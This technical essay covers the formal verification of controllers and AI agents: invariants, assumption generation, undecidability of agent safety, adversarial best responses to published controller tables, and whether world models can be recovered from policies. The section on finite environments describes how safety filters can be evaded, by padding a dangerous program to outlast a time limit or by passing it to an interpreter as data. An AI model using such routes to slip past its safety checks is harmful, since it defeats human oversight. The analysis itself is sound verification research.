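The thermostat gives a simple example. Suppose it takes an accurate reading once a minute. With the burner on, the room warms by between 0.1 and 0.5 degrees a minute, and with the burner off it cools by at most 0.5 degrees. Temperatures from 18.5 to 21.5 degrees, with either memory state, then form an invariant:

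- Below 19 degrees, the table has "burner on" in both memory states, so the next temperature is between 18.6 and 19.5.
- Above 21 degrees, it has "burner off" in both, so the next temperature is between 20.5 and 21.5.
- From 19 to 21 degrees, the setting depends on the memory, but a change of half a degree in either direction stays within the set.

A house that starts in this range therefore never freezes. Besides the table, the proof needs the accurate thermometer and the limits on heating and cooling. If an open window in January cools the room by 0.1 degrees a minute even with the burner on, the second check fails at 18.5 degrees.

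A barrier certificate describes an invariant with a function B that assigns a number to each joint state. B is zero or less at every starting state and positive at every bad state, and no single step can take it from zero or less to a positive value. For the thermostat, B can be the temperature's distance from 20 degrees, minus 1.5. A function is convenient when there are infinitely many states, because they can't be checked one by one.

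If every step carries some risk, as at the risky dock, a certificate can still bound the total risk. Let B be 0 for ok, 0.01 for low and 1 for destroyed. At the fast risky dock, the average value of B rises by at most 0.001 per step from each of these states. A fully charged robot starts at 0, so the average is at most 0.1 after 100 steps. Since B is never negative and equals 1 for a destroyed robot, the chance of destruction within 100 steps is at most 10%, close to the exact 9.3%. The check still covers only one step, but the bound now grows with the horizon.

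*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) uses an invariant to verify a neural network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. The invariant is the set of states where the concentration in the patient's blood is within a safe limit. For each dose, the network must keep the current concentration plus the dose's peak contribution within that limit. Sirman and colleagues prove that meeting this single-dose condition is enough for any number of doses. By their account, tools that compute the reachable states step by step cannot give guarantees for an unlimited time, because their approximation errors compound. The proof models the body as a single compartment and assumes that each dose has time to peak before the next one. The concentration may still exceed the limit in a patient who absorbs or clears the drug at different rates from those in the model.

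A guarantee for all time also needs the one-step assumption to hold at every step. Suppose the assumption has a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step, given that it has held until then. The chance that it holds for a million steps is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 37%. If one failure is fatal, this is also the chance of survival. A thermostat that takes a reading every minute reaches a million steps in just under two years.

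The loop can often recover from a single failure. If someone opens a window until the room cools to 17 degrees and then closes it, the burner is already on and the room returns to 18.5 degrees within 15 minutes. Designers can also check states outside the invariant to show that the loop returns to the invariant from them.

### The weakest assumption that is enough

Given an explicit controller and a desired property, one can also calculate what the environment has to do for the property to hold. Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer (2002) developed an algorithm for this in *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification*. The usual approach at the time was to check a software component against all possible environments, which they consider too pessimistic because a component only has to work in particular ones.

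Their algorithm gives one of three answers. The property may hold in every environment, or no environment may be able to ensure it. Otherwise, the algorithm produces a finite-state machine that describes exactly those environments in which the property holds. It works as follows:

1. Combine the component with a machine that enters an error state when a violation of the property occurs. Hide the component's internal moves, which the environment cannot control.
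2. Work backwards from the error state. If the component can get from some state to the error by internal moves alone, treat that state as an error too. If this includes the start state, no environment can ensure the property.
3. For each sequence of moves by the environment, work out where the combined machine could be. If it could be in an error state, forbid the sequence. The sequences that remain are the assumption.

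Giannakopoulou and colleagues prove that this assumption is the weakest possible. An environment satisfies it if and only if the component has the property when it runs in that environment.

For example, suppose the thermostat's burner must never stay on for more than three readings in a row. Under its table, the thermostat violates this requirement exactly when a reading below 19 degrees is followed by three readings of 21 or below. The weakest assumption that prevents this is that at least one of the three readings after any reading below 19 is above 21. If the room warms by at most half a degree a minute and the thermostat takes a reading every minute, that assumption cannot hold on a cold day, because warming from 19 to 21 degrees takes at least four minutes. The engineer learns, without testing the thermostat in a house, that meeting the requirement takes a stronger boiler or less frequent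 readings.

Giannakopoulou and colleagues checked the control software of an experimental NASA Mars rover against a property that a developer suspected the code might violate, though he could not produce an example. The component, its locks and the property together had 524 states, while the resulting assumption about the rest of the software had 7. It required the rest of the software to take a lock before reading a certain variable and to hold the lock until it had cleared the variable, and the design satisfied this requirement.

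In its original form, the method covers only properties of the type "this never happens", so it can't handle a property such as "the burner is off again and again". Its third step takes exponential time in the number of states in the worst case. A weakest assumption may also be useless, for instance if the only way to satisfy it is to hold a lock forever, so that the component never does anything.

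Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, apply the idea to a plane that steers itself along a taxiway. A neural network estimates the plane's position and heading from camera images, and a simple controller uses the estimates to steer left, right or straight ahead. The camera and the network are too complicated to verify, so Păsăreanu and colleagues compute an assumption about them, which is the set of estimate sequences that are certain to keep the plane safe. In the coarsest version, the model of the controller and the plane has 99 states and the assumption has 7; in the finest, they have 92,709 and 301.

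If the assumption refers to the plane's true position, it can allow more estimates, but the plane can't check it directly while moving, because it relies on the network to estimate that position. An assumption about the estimates alone is easy to monitor, but it has to forbid more sequences of estimates, and for some systems it forbids all of them.

The assumption is also only as reliable as the model of the plane. The plane starts on the centre line, where the assumption allows even wrong estimates if they lead to the command "go straight". This is safe in the model, where a plane on the centre line that goes straight stays on it, but the model leaves out crosswind, which could push a real plane off the line.

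Păsăreanu and colleagues also estimate how often the assumption would fail, based on the network's errors on 11,108 images. Over a long enough horizon, the chance of a violation approaches 1, although it grows much more slowly for a more accurate network. In their design, a monitor aborts the run when the assumption is violated, so a violation causes a delay rather than an accident if the plane can stop safely.

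A proof doesn't have to use the weakest assumption. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) notes that the assumptions a learning algorithm finds are often much smaller than the weakest one. A smaller assumption may be easier to check. The advantage of the weakest assumption is that an engineer can safely reject any environment that fails it.

For the battery robot, the weakest assumption is a single inequality. Its expected life from a full battery is 10 + (10r + 1)/d, so a life of at least 500 steps requires

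10r + 1 ≥ 490d.

The dock may destroy the robot on at most 2.0% of docking steps when r = 0.9, and at most 0.4% when r = 0.1. Above 2.2%, no dock is good enough, even if every docking step that doesn't destroy the robot restores its battery.

The inequality also works if r and d change from one docking step to the next, as long as every docking step satisfies it. To show this, we can assign the value 500 to ok, 490 to low and 0 to destroyed. For a working step, one plus the average value of the next state is 500. For a docking step, it is 491 + 10r − 490d, which is at least 490 whenever the inequality holds. These values are therefore lower limits on the expected life.

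Extraction helps most here, because the robot's rules let an engineer turn a requirement on the robot's life into a requirement on the dock, and test the dock directly. Without the rules, the engineer could only try out docks and record how long the robot lasts, much as Zhang and colleagues have to search for failures of a black-box controller. If r is known to be 0.9 and d is constant, 146 docking steps without a loss would show with 95% confidence that d is within the limit for 500 steps. A guarantee that the robot survives for ever would require d to be exactly zero, which no number of successful docking steps can establish.

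## Theoretical limits when the environment is unbounded or hostile

Anyone who knows r and d for a dock can calculate the battery robot's entire long-run behaviour, but only because the environment is small. If the environment can store unlimited information, there may be no general method for calculating the outcome, even from the controller's complete table and a complete description of the environment. If the environment includes an opponent, the guarantee holds only while the opponent stays within an assumed limit, which it has a reason to break.

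### A known table on an unlimited tape

A Turing machine is a finite-state controller whose environment is a tape, an endless row of cells that each hold a symbol. At each step, the machine reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there, moves one cell left or right, and updates its memory. Each cell keeps the last symbol the machine wrote in it, so the environment has no hidden features.

A universal machine can run any computer program encoded on its starting tape. Neary and Woods (2011), in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, survey the smallest ones known. One of their own machines has 15 memory states and two symbols, and Schuurmans (2023) reproduces its table in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. The machine starts in state A, on a tape with 0 in all but finitely many cells. The table entry "0, right, B" means write 0, move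 right and go to state B.

| Memory state | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, right, B | 1, right, A |
| B | 1, right, C | 1, right, A |
| C | 0, left, G | 0, left, E |
| D | 0, left, F | 1, left, E |
| E | 1, right, A | 1, left, D |
| F | 1, left, D | 1, left, D |
| G | 0, left, H | 1, left, G |
| H | 1, left, I | 1, left, G |
| I | 0, right, A | 1, left, J |
| J | 1, left, K | halt |
| K | 0, right, L | 1, right, N |
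| L | 0, right, M | 1, right, L |
| M | 0, left, B | 1, right, L |
| N | 0, left, C | 0, right, O |
| O | 0, right, N | 1, right, N |

Some starting tapes are easy to analyse. If every cell holds 0, the machine never halts. It sweeps back and forth over a row of alternating 1s and 0s and adds a 1 at each end with every sweep. If the only 1s are two and three cells to the left of the start, it halts after seven moves. But no algorithm gives the right answer for every starting tape. The argument goes back to Turing in 1936:

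1. Suppose a program D could decide, for every starting tape, whether the machine halts.
2. Since the machine is universal, any program and its input can be encoded as a starting tape on which the machine halts exactly if the program does. D would therefore decide halting for all programs.
3. Write a program P that takes the text of a program, uses D to find out whether that program halts when given its own text, and then does the opposite.
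4. Run P on its own text. If D's answer is "halts", P runs forever, and if D's answer is "runs forever", P halts. D is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

At the battery robot's docks, the engineer lacked information, and measuring r and d supplied it. Here the engineer already has the controller's table, the rules of the tape and the contents of every cell, which together determine whether the machine halts. If it does halt, anyone who runs it will eventually see that, but a machine that is still running after a billion steps may halt later. No formula can give a safe deadline for each tape, because running the machine until the deadline would then decide whether it halts.

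The theorem doesn't apply to every table. Neary and Woods report that halting is decidable for machines with one state and for two-symbol machines with two or three states. They also describe a two-state machine that is universal even though it cannot write. It only moves over a fixed, infinite two-dimensional pattern, but its position can store two numbers of any size, which is enough for universality.

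The same controller can also be predictable in one class of environments and unpredictable in another. Langton's ant moves over an infinite grid of black and white cells. It turns right on a white cell and left on a black one, then flips the cell's colour and steps forward. If the ant's heading counts as part of the environment, the controller has a single memory state, like the battery robot's. *Complexity of Langton's Ant* (Gajardo, Moreira and Goles) proves that some questions about the ant's path are undecidable when the grid may start with an infinite pattern. On an all-white grid, the ant wanders irregularly for about 10,000 steps and then repeats a 104-step sequence of moves that carries it away diagonally. Simulations that start with finitely many black cells have always ended in this sequence, but *How Long Can the Escaping Ant Be Confined?* (Etse, 2026) reports that nobody has proved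 they must. If they must, questions about the ant's path on such grids are decidable, because one can run the ant until the sequence appears.

Turing's argument fails at step 2 for a finite environment, because a tape of m cells cannot hold programs of every length. The 15-state machine on such a tape has at most 15 · m · 2ᵐ joint states, so within that many steps it must halt, run off the end or start repeating itself. With ten cells, the limit is 153,600 steps, which a computer can simulate at once. With 100 cells, it is about 1.9 × 10³³ steps, and a simulation running a billion steps a second might take 60 million billion years.

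### Language models with external memory

Software agents built on language models have a similar structure. The model reads a limited amount of text, called its context window, and produces more text. Schuurmans points out that such a model, if deterministic, is equivalent to a finite-state machine, so in principle it has a finite table, though one far too large to print.

He connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory that could grow without limit, and wrote a prompt for each of the 15 states in the table above. Simple text-matching code carried symbols between the model and the memory. To prove that the combination was universal, he had to check only 29 cases, because state F acts the same way on both symbols. The model got all 29 right without any change to its weights, but the prompts needed careful wording, and some other models failed.

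*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) replaces the separate memory with a growing string. The model's output is appended to the string, which the model reads through a sliding window. With a suitable prompt, a Llama 4 model correctly executed all 1,857 rules of another universal system. Networks with random weights could do the same once a trained encoder and decoder translated the symbols.

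*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes an agent with three rules: run program p on the user's input; if p finishes, run program q; then stop. If q is dangerous and p is not, the agent is safe on a given input exactly when p never finishes on it. For a suitable p, no algorithm can decide for every input whether p finishes, even though the agent's own table has only three entries.

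The paper's theorems are weaker than its title suggests. They rule out a method that reaches the right verdict on every agent, but not one that proves some agents safe and gives no verdict on the rest. An engineer can choose a design that such a method can handle, for example by restricting how the agent uses its memory. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) analyses agents that split each task into a limited number of subtasks and cannot rewrite earlier results. These agents are equivalent to finite-state machines with a stack, for which halting is decidable even if the stack has no size limit.

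### Checking a controller against every environment

A manufacturer who sells a controller to unknown customers has the opposite problem. The controller's table is small, but there is no particular environment to combine it with. Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper introduced module checking for this case. It starts from the tree of everything that could happen in the maximal environment. Each actual environment cuts some branches off this tree but leaves at least one at every point. Module checking tests whether a specification holds in every tree that can result, while ordinary model checking tests a single tree.

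The exponential increase in checking time mentioned earlier comes from the length of the specification, not the size of the system. *On the Complexity of ATL and ATL\* Module Checking* (2017) gives the known result that for CTL, a standard branching-time logic, checking a specification of fixed length takes time polynomial in the size of the system. Checking a one-line requirement can therefore be feasible even for a large table.

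Checking the controller becomes harder if the environment cannot see the controller's memory, as most users cannot. *New results on pushdown module checking with imperfect information* (2011) cites a proof that the worst-case time is then exponential in the size of the system as well. An environment without this information must behave the same way in all situations it cannot distinguish. The checker must therefore track sets of memory states, and 20 memory states have about a million subsets.

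Even if module checking took no computation, few useful requirements would pass it. Suppose the requirement is that the battery robot can always get back to work. Some environments leave only one branch of the tree, and there "can" means "will". A deterministic controller therefore meets the requirement in every environment only if it keeps returning to work on every sequence of observations. The robot fails on the sequence "low, low, low, …". To pass, it would need a different rule, such as working on every tenth step whatever the light shows, which might drain an empty battery further. Requirements about the battery concern outcomes in the world, so no rule could meet them in every environment.

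### An opponent who knows the table

The environment that defeats a controller may look contrived, like a dock that never restores the battery. It becomes a practical concern if someone wants the controller to fail. Let b be the opponent's action at each step. With the controller fixed, the probability of moving from (s, n) to (s′, n′) is

η(n′ | n, z) · Σₐ δ(a | n, z) · T(s′ | s, a, b), with z = O(s).

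The only choice left in this formula is b, so the two-player game is now a Markov decision process, a planning problem for one player. If the opponent knows all the terms and can see the joint state, standard algorithms find the best response in time polynomial in the number of joint states.

*Adversarial Policies* (2019) uses this reduction for opponents of trained networks with fixed weights. The opponent doesn't know how the network chooses its actions, so the transition probabilities are unknown even if the rules of the game are public. The opponent therefore has to learn by playing. A published table removes this difficulty because it contains δ and η. If the controller is deterministic and the opponent sees its observations, the opponent can also use the table to track the controller's memory state at every step.

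Having the controller's table can save a great many trials. Suppose a controller gives up if its opponent makes a particular sequence of 20 left or right moves, and does nothing unusual before that. Without the table, someone may have to try up to 1,048,576 sequences to find the right one, which can be read off from 20 of the table's entries. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) proves more generally that, even in a game of constant size, a learner who sees only the actions of a player with a fixed, unknown policy may need a number of games that grows exponentially with the length of each game.

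Publishing a controller's table doesn't always help its opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a controller that picks each option with probability 1/3 does equally well whether or not its opponent knows the table. An opponent who knows a deterministic controller's table and memory state can win every round. Designers can also use the table to compute the best response to their controller before an opponent does, and then repair the controller.

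An opponent without limits could carry out the replay construction from the earlier proof, so a guarantee about an outcome in the world has to specify what the opponent cannot do. In the thermostat example, suppose someone wants to make the room as cold as possible and can open a large window for at most three minutes in total. While the window is open, the room cools by two degrees a minute with the burner off and by one degree a minute with it on. As before, the thermostat takes a reading every minute, and the room cools by at most half a degree a minute when the window is closed and the burner is off.

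If the opponent opens the window at 21 degrees while the thermostat is heating, the room falls to 18. The table shows that the opponent can do more damage by waiting until the room is at 19 degrees and the thermostat is idle. The burner then stays off for the first minute, and the room falls to 17, then 16, then 15. No other timing makes the room colder, so the engineer can guarantee that it never falls below 15 degrees. But if the opponent can keep the window open for 20 minutes, the same plan takes the room to two degrees below zero.

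The three-minute limit is the weak point of the guarantee. Ten years of records would be good evidence of how long a window stays open when the wind blows it open, but they are poor evidence about a person who has read the guarantee and knows that breaking the limit defeats it. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) assumes an attacker who can train against a fixed network but cannot inspect its weights or interfere with the environment in other ways. Publishing an extracted table would undermine the first restriction even if the weights stayed secret, because the table contains what the attacker would have looked for in them.

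### Environments that change because of the controller

People may also change their behaviour because a controller is there, without wanting it to fail. Suppose a cleaner notices that the battery robot docks only when its light is low, and starts using the dock's socket at other times. The cleaner doesn't always reconnect the dock afterwards, so r falls from 0.9 to 0.1. If d is 0.01, the robot's expected life falls from 1,010 steps to 210. The engineer measured r correctly, but did so before the robot arrived and the cleaner started using the socket.

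Deploying the cleaner changes the transition function T itself. A room that warms up when the burner is on also responds to its controller, but T already describes that response. Perdomo and colleagues formalized the corresponding problem for predictions in 2020 as performative prediction. When people act on a model's predictions, the data the model should predict can change. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying such a model as an intervention on the population it describes. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) mentions a case from finance in which traders using the Black-Scholes-Merton model of option prices behaved in ways that made the model more accurate.

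The engineer can make the cleaner's habits part of the environment's state. T is then fixed again, but it has to describe how cleaners react to robots, and data from before deployment contain no information about that. A more cautious solution is to widen the environment class so that the engineer doesn't have to predict the cleaner's habits. If r is at least 0.1 and d is at most 0.01 whatever the cleaner does, the robot's expected life is at least 210 steps.

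Another response is to measure again after deployment and adjust. This may lead to what Perdomo and colleagues call performative stability, where predictions match the outcomes that follow from acting on them, but a stable point can still be a bad one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can be calibrated on the outcomes it helps produce and still have the highest expected loss of the models compared.

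If an event happens with probability p whenever the forecast is p, every forecast is calibrated. But the expected squared error is 0.25, the highest possible here, for a forecast of 0.5 and zero for a forecast of 1. Similarly, finding after deployment that the environment model is accurate does not show that the controller has led to a good environment.

### Observations without an entry

The arguments so far assume that the table has an entry for every combination of state and symbol that occurs, but some published tables have gaps. *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (Neary and Woods, 2007) describes a machine with three states and three symbols (0, 1 and b) whose table covers only eight of the nine combinations. When the machine reads 1 in its first state, it writes b, moves left and goes to its second state. If the tape cell it moves to holds b, the table has no instruction.

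Neary and Woods designed the machine for tapes filled on both sides of the input with specified repeating patterns, and on those tapes it runs forever. On a tape with b immediately to the left of a 1, it can get stuck after one step. Whether the table has enough entries therefore depends on the environment class.

In a physical system, the table may have no column for the missing observation. Even with only ten units, the quantized bottleneck that Koul and colleagues use would have 59,049 possible codes for an image, and the table has columns only for those that came up in the recorded runs. A new kind of image may produce a code without a column, or it may produce a familiar code, in which case the controller treats the new situation as an old one and nothing appears to be wrong.

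A thermostat whose sensor cable breaks might receive a reading of 85 degrees. Because 85 is above 21, its table gives the entry "burner off", and the house freezes even though the table covers every possible reading.

Engineers often add a default entry, such as "if the observation is not on the list, stop". This makes the table complete, so they can prove from the table alone that the controller sends the stop command for every unlisted observation. The proof doesn't cover observations that an encoder has mistaken for familiar ones. It also doesn't show that stopping is safe, which may depend on whether the controller is running a robot in a corridor or a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

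### Finite environments and engineered bounds

A natural objection to the argument from Turing machines is that no real tape is endless and engineers limit what a system can reach. They give programs a time limit, fix the size of the memory, lock the door to the dock and switch the robot off after a set number of steps.

With fixed limits, an algorithm can exist. Franco and Gershenson prove that an agent's safety is decidable if its context, the values it handles and the running time of its tools are all bounded, and if there is an algorithm for recognizing a dangerous request. The reason is the same as for the 15-state machine on a finite tape. If the system switches off after T steps, simulating T steps is enough.

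The computation may still be too long. Franco and Gershenson report that the bounded problem is PSPACE-complete, and most computer scientists believe that such problems have no efficient general solution. Particular systems can be far easier to analyse. Etse proves that Langton's ant leaves any connected region of d cells within 2ᵈ steps. For a strip two cells high and 20 long, this limit is about a trillion steps, but Etse also proves a tighter limit for strips two cells high, which gives 114 steps for this one. Engineers who control the environment's layout can often choose one that is quick to analyse.

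The bounds also have to hold in practice. Franco and Gershenson show that removing the limit on running time or on values makes the question undecidable again. A list of approved tools may not limit the agent if it includes a program interpreter, because the agent can pass any program to the interpreter as data. A filter that checks only what programs do within a time limit will miss a dangerous program altered to waste that much time first. The altered program does no harm on a computer that enforces the limit, but it may if the agent can send it to another computer.

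Even if an environment is finite, information about it can be missing. The battery robot's environment has only three states, but the engineer still has to find out what r and d are, and whether anyone can change them.

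## Whether the environment can be read off the controller

A controller that works well in its environment presumably reflects something about it. The battery robot docks when its light is low because docking restores its battery. If working restored the battery instead, the robot would need a different rule. If success always required a model of the environment, a complete extraction would contain the missing transition function T, and anyone could compute the long-run behaviour from the controller alone. This is the strongest objection to the argument so far, and four results published since 1970 seem to support it.

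They differ in what they count as a model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that even the newer term "world model" is ambiguous, since researchers apply it to video generators, learned simulators and predictors of an action's effects. The objection requires a model that gives the probabilities in T accurately enough to predict how the closed loop behaves.

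### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a system that takes a random state with fixed probabilities. A regulator responds, and the state and the response together fix an outcome. The regulator is optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which Conant and Ashby measure by the outcome's entropy (zero if the outcome is always the same). Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator is a function of the system's state, so it always gives the same response to the same state. The proof has two steps:

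1. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes gives one response to a state and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would lower the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal after all.
2. All the responses that an optimal regulator gives to a state therefore lead to the same outcome. Keeping one of them and dropping the rest changes no outcome and makes the regulator simpler.

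Conant and Ashby call the resulting function a model of the system. They concede that some optimal regulators are not models, but consider these unnecessarily complex.

This kind of model contains little information. In an example house where cold and mild days are equally likely, the table gives the indoor temperature for each burner setting.

| Burner | Cold day | Mild day |
|---|---|---|
| on | 20° | 30° |
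| off | 10° | 20° |

The optimal regulator turns the burner on when it is cold and off when it is mild, so the house is always at 20 degrees. If every entry were ten degrees lower, the same rule would still be optimal, because a house that is always at 10 degrees is just as predictable. The rule therefore doesn't determine what the burner does to the temperature. *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* repeats the example of a thermostat that counts as good by this standard of predictability because it reliably heats a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit.

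The function may even be constant. If the boiler had a governor that kept the house at 20 degrees on both kinds of day, "always on" would also be optimal, and the setting would carry no information about the weather. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism and does not accept a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model. The 1970 theorem also assumes that the regulator observes the system's state perfectly. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2021) extends it to imperfect knowledge and proposes a stricter notion of model. But the 1970 theorem itself gives the objection very little support.

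### The internal model principle

Francis and Wonham's *The internal model principle of control theory* (1976) requires more of the controller and so reaches a stronger conclusion. It concerns linear systems subject to disturbances of a known type, such as constant or periodic ones. The controller must keep the loop stable and bring the error to exactly zero, even after small changes in the system's parameters. Francis and Wonham prove that any such controller must use feedback from the error and contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances.

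For example, suppose a room loses w degrees a minute, where w is constant but unknown, and a unit can heat or cool it by any amount. If the unit's output is u and its strength is g, the temperature changes by g·u − w each minute. The controller stores a number m, and the error is the current temperature minus 20. Each minute, the controller sets u to m minus half the error, then lowers m by a tenth of the error. Since m stops changing only when the error is zero, the room settles at exactly 20 degrees, with m equal to w/g. Without m, the room would settle 2w/g degrees too cold.

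The stored number is the internal model. It stays constant when there is no error, just as the heat loss stays constant. To cancel a loss that rises and falls every day, the controller would need an oscillator with a 24-hour period. Someone who extracted these rules could therefore work out which types of disturbance the controller can cancel.

But we can't tell from the rules how large the disturbance is or how the room responds. This controller reaches 20 degrees for every value of w and every strength g between 0 and about 4.4. The principle applies only to controllers that tolerate some variation in the system, so their rules always fit more than one system. After an hour of running, we could work out the ratio w/g from m, but that information comes from the room's temperature readings, not the rules.

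The principle does not apply to a household thermostat, because a thermostat keeps the temperature within a range and never brings the error to zero. No finite-state controller could bring the error to zero for every w, because it has only finitely many output levels.

### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) makes much weaker assumptions. The controller and environment are deterministic machines that run in discrete steps, and the controller may see only part of the environment's state. An observer chooses a set of good joint states, and the controller is a good regulator if that set contains a non-empty invariant set.

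The invariant also gives each memory state a "belief", which is the set of environment states that the invariant pairs with it. Virgo and colleagues prove that the controller is a good regulator with that invariant exactly when these beliefs meet three conditions:

- They update consistently. If an environment state is possible given the old belief, the action and the new reading, the new belief includes it.
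- Every environment state in a belief is a good one for that memory state.
- At least one memory state has a non-empty belief.

The first condition restates the fact that the loop never leaves the invariant.

The earlier thermostat example had an invariant from 18.5 to 21.5 degrees in either memory state. (Its room can warm or cool at a range of speeds, but Virgo and colleagues consider the extension to such cases straightforward.) An observer can therefore say that the thermostat always believes the room is between 18.5 and 21.5 degrees. A smaller invariant starts at 18.6 degrees when the memory state is "heating", because the burner has just been on. An observer who uses this invariant attributes a different belief to the same thermostat, and both interpretations satisfy the theorem.

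Some models of this kind are trivial. A doorstop with a single state counts as a good regulator if the door stays open, and its "belief" about the door never changes. A detective who eliminates suspects changes their beliefs as evidence comes in, and Virgo and colleagues would expect the model attributed to the detective to reflect real knowledge of the case. They say many systems fall between these two cases.

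The theorem doesn't let an observer recover the environment from the controller, because the observer needs T to check that a set is an invariant. The environment may also be hypothetical. If the same thermostat would succeed in two different houses, an observer can interpret it as having a model of either one, and the thermostat's table gives no reason to prefer one interpretation.

### Transition probabilities from either-or choices

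Richens and colleagues come closest to supporting the objection, because they recover numerical transition probabilities from a policy. Their agents receive a goal as an additional input. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. Within a sequence, the agent must reach each subgoal now, at the next step or eventually. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

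The environment must have finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the agent must observe the state fully. The agent must be deterministic and competent. For every goal of depth D or less, its chance of success must be at least 1 − f times the best possible chance, where f is its failure rate. For any D above 1, the policy then determines an estimate p̂ of each transition probability p, with

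|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((D − 1)(1 − f)) ).

Suppose a version of the battery robot accepts such goals and is competent at the fast safe dock, where a docking step restores the battery with probability r = 0.9. An engineer who doesn't know r can recover it from the robot's choices as follows:

1. With the light on ok, give the robot an either-or goal about 100 later docking steps, all taken with the light on low. Either it works first and then at most k of those steps restore the battery, or it docks first and then more than k of them do.
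2. Note the robot's first action, which shows which alternative it has chosen. It doesn't have to carry out the 100 docking steps.
3. Repeat this for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, until the robot first chooses "at most k".
4. Divide that k by 100.

A robot that always picks the more likely alternative switches at k = 90, because the chance of at most 89 restorations is 42% and the chance of at most 90 is 55%. This gives an estimate of 0.9. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may pick the less likely alternative if that alternative is at least half as likely as the other. It can switch at 89, 90 or 91, so the estimate is off by at most 0.01, which is tighter than the general formula's bound of 0.04.

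For r = 0.9, the formula gives these limits on the error:

| Docking steps in the goal | Depth | f = 0 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 20,001 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.009 |

An agent that achieves even a tenth of the best possible success rate on long enough goals determines r closely. The proof uses only a small family of either-or choices like these, not every goal of a given depth.

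Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on random runs of different lengths, and those trained on longer runs could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's condition, but the average error of the recovered probabilities still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√D. This suggests the procedure may work for agents that fail on some goals, although the environment was small and fully observed.

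*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that simpler goals are enough. Each goal offers a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. If an optimal robot prefers 21 restorations in a row to a single failed docking step, but prefers the single failure to 22 restorations, then r is between 0.897 and 0.901. With these goals, the error shrinks at least as fast as (log D)/D.

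### Agents and events that the theorem leaves out

The policy of an agent that is competent only at immediate goals need not reveal the environment's transition probabilities. If the goal is for the light to show "ok" at the next step, a robot with a low battery should dock whether r is 0.9 or 0.1, as long as working doesn't restore the battery. Its choice therefore doesn't reveal r. Richens and colleagues prove that even when such an agent is optimal, its policy may place no limits on the transition probabilities.

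The procedure also can't be applied to a controller without a goal input, such as the original battery robot's. Its table has a column for each reading of the light but none for goals, so there is no way to input the choice.

Cifuentes sets a stricter competence condition for agents that choose at random, requiring a failure rate below 0.5. The condition is stricter because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives always has at least half the best possible chance of success, even though nothing about the environment can be inferred from its choices.

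The theorem requires that every state be reachable from every other. Neither risky dock meets this requirement, because a destroyed robot never works again. The theorem therefore doesn't cover d, the number that determines whether the robot survives in the long run.

Rare events are hard to recover even if they are reversible. Suppose each docking step has a 0.5% chance of tripping a fuse, which someone then resets. The chance of no trips in 100 docking steps is 61%, so an optimal robot chooses "at most 0" immediately and the estimate is zero. For an event with a probability of one in a million, the goal would need about 700,000 docking steps to give a nonzero estimate. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a limited horizon or a positive failure rate may not need to learn some rare transitions.

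Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that observe only part of the state, provided the goals refer to the true state. But if the goals refer only to observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. In the earlier example of the circuit in the wall, if all of the robot's goals concern its battery light, the same policy is optimal whether or not docking burns out the circuit. A goal that mentions the circuit could reveal more, but only an engineer who already suspected the circuit would think to include such a goal.

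### How much of the objection survives

The procedure's only input is the policy, so it returns the same model wherever the agent is. If the engineer moves the goal-accepting robot from the fast safe dock to the slow one without retraining it, the procedure still returns 0.9 for r, although r is now 0.1. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the robot is no longer competent in the required sense. But competence is a property of the closed loop, so the engineer can't detect its loss from the policy alone and needs trials at the new dock or a model of it.

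The model may also be wrong about the environment in which the agent trained. Richens and colleagues describe a variant of the theorem for an agent that acts almost optimally according to its own world model. The same procedure then recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate, because the agent makes the same choices in either case.

Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs strictly more causal knowledge to adapt to new environments than to adapt to new goals in the same environment. Suppose that in a training building the fuse trips exactly when the dock overheats. The transition probabilities don't show whether the heat trips the fuse or the tripped fuse stops the cooling fan. An agent can pursue any goal in that building without knowing which is true, but if someone replaces the fan, what happens next depends on it.

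At the other extreme, a controller for one narrow task may contain no recoverable model. The Pong machine from the first section played its game even though, in every recorded state, the next memory state did not depend on the observation. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour can arise without internal representations, because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues reject this for general agents, but their result on immediate goals is compatible with it for simpler agents.

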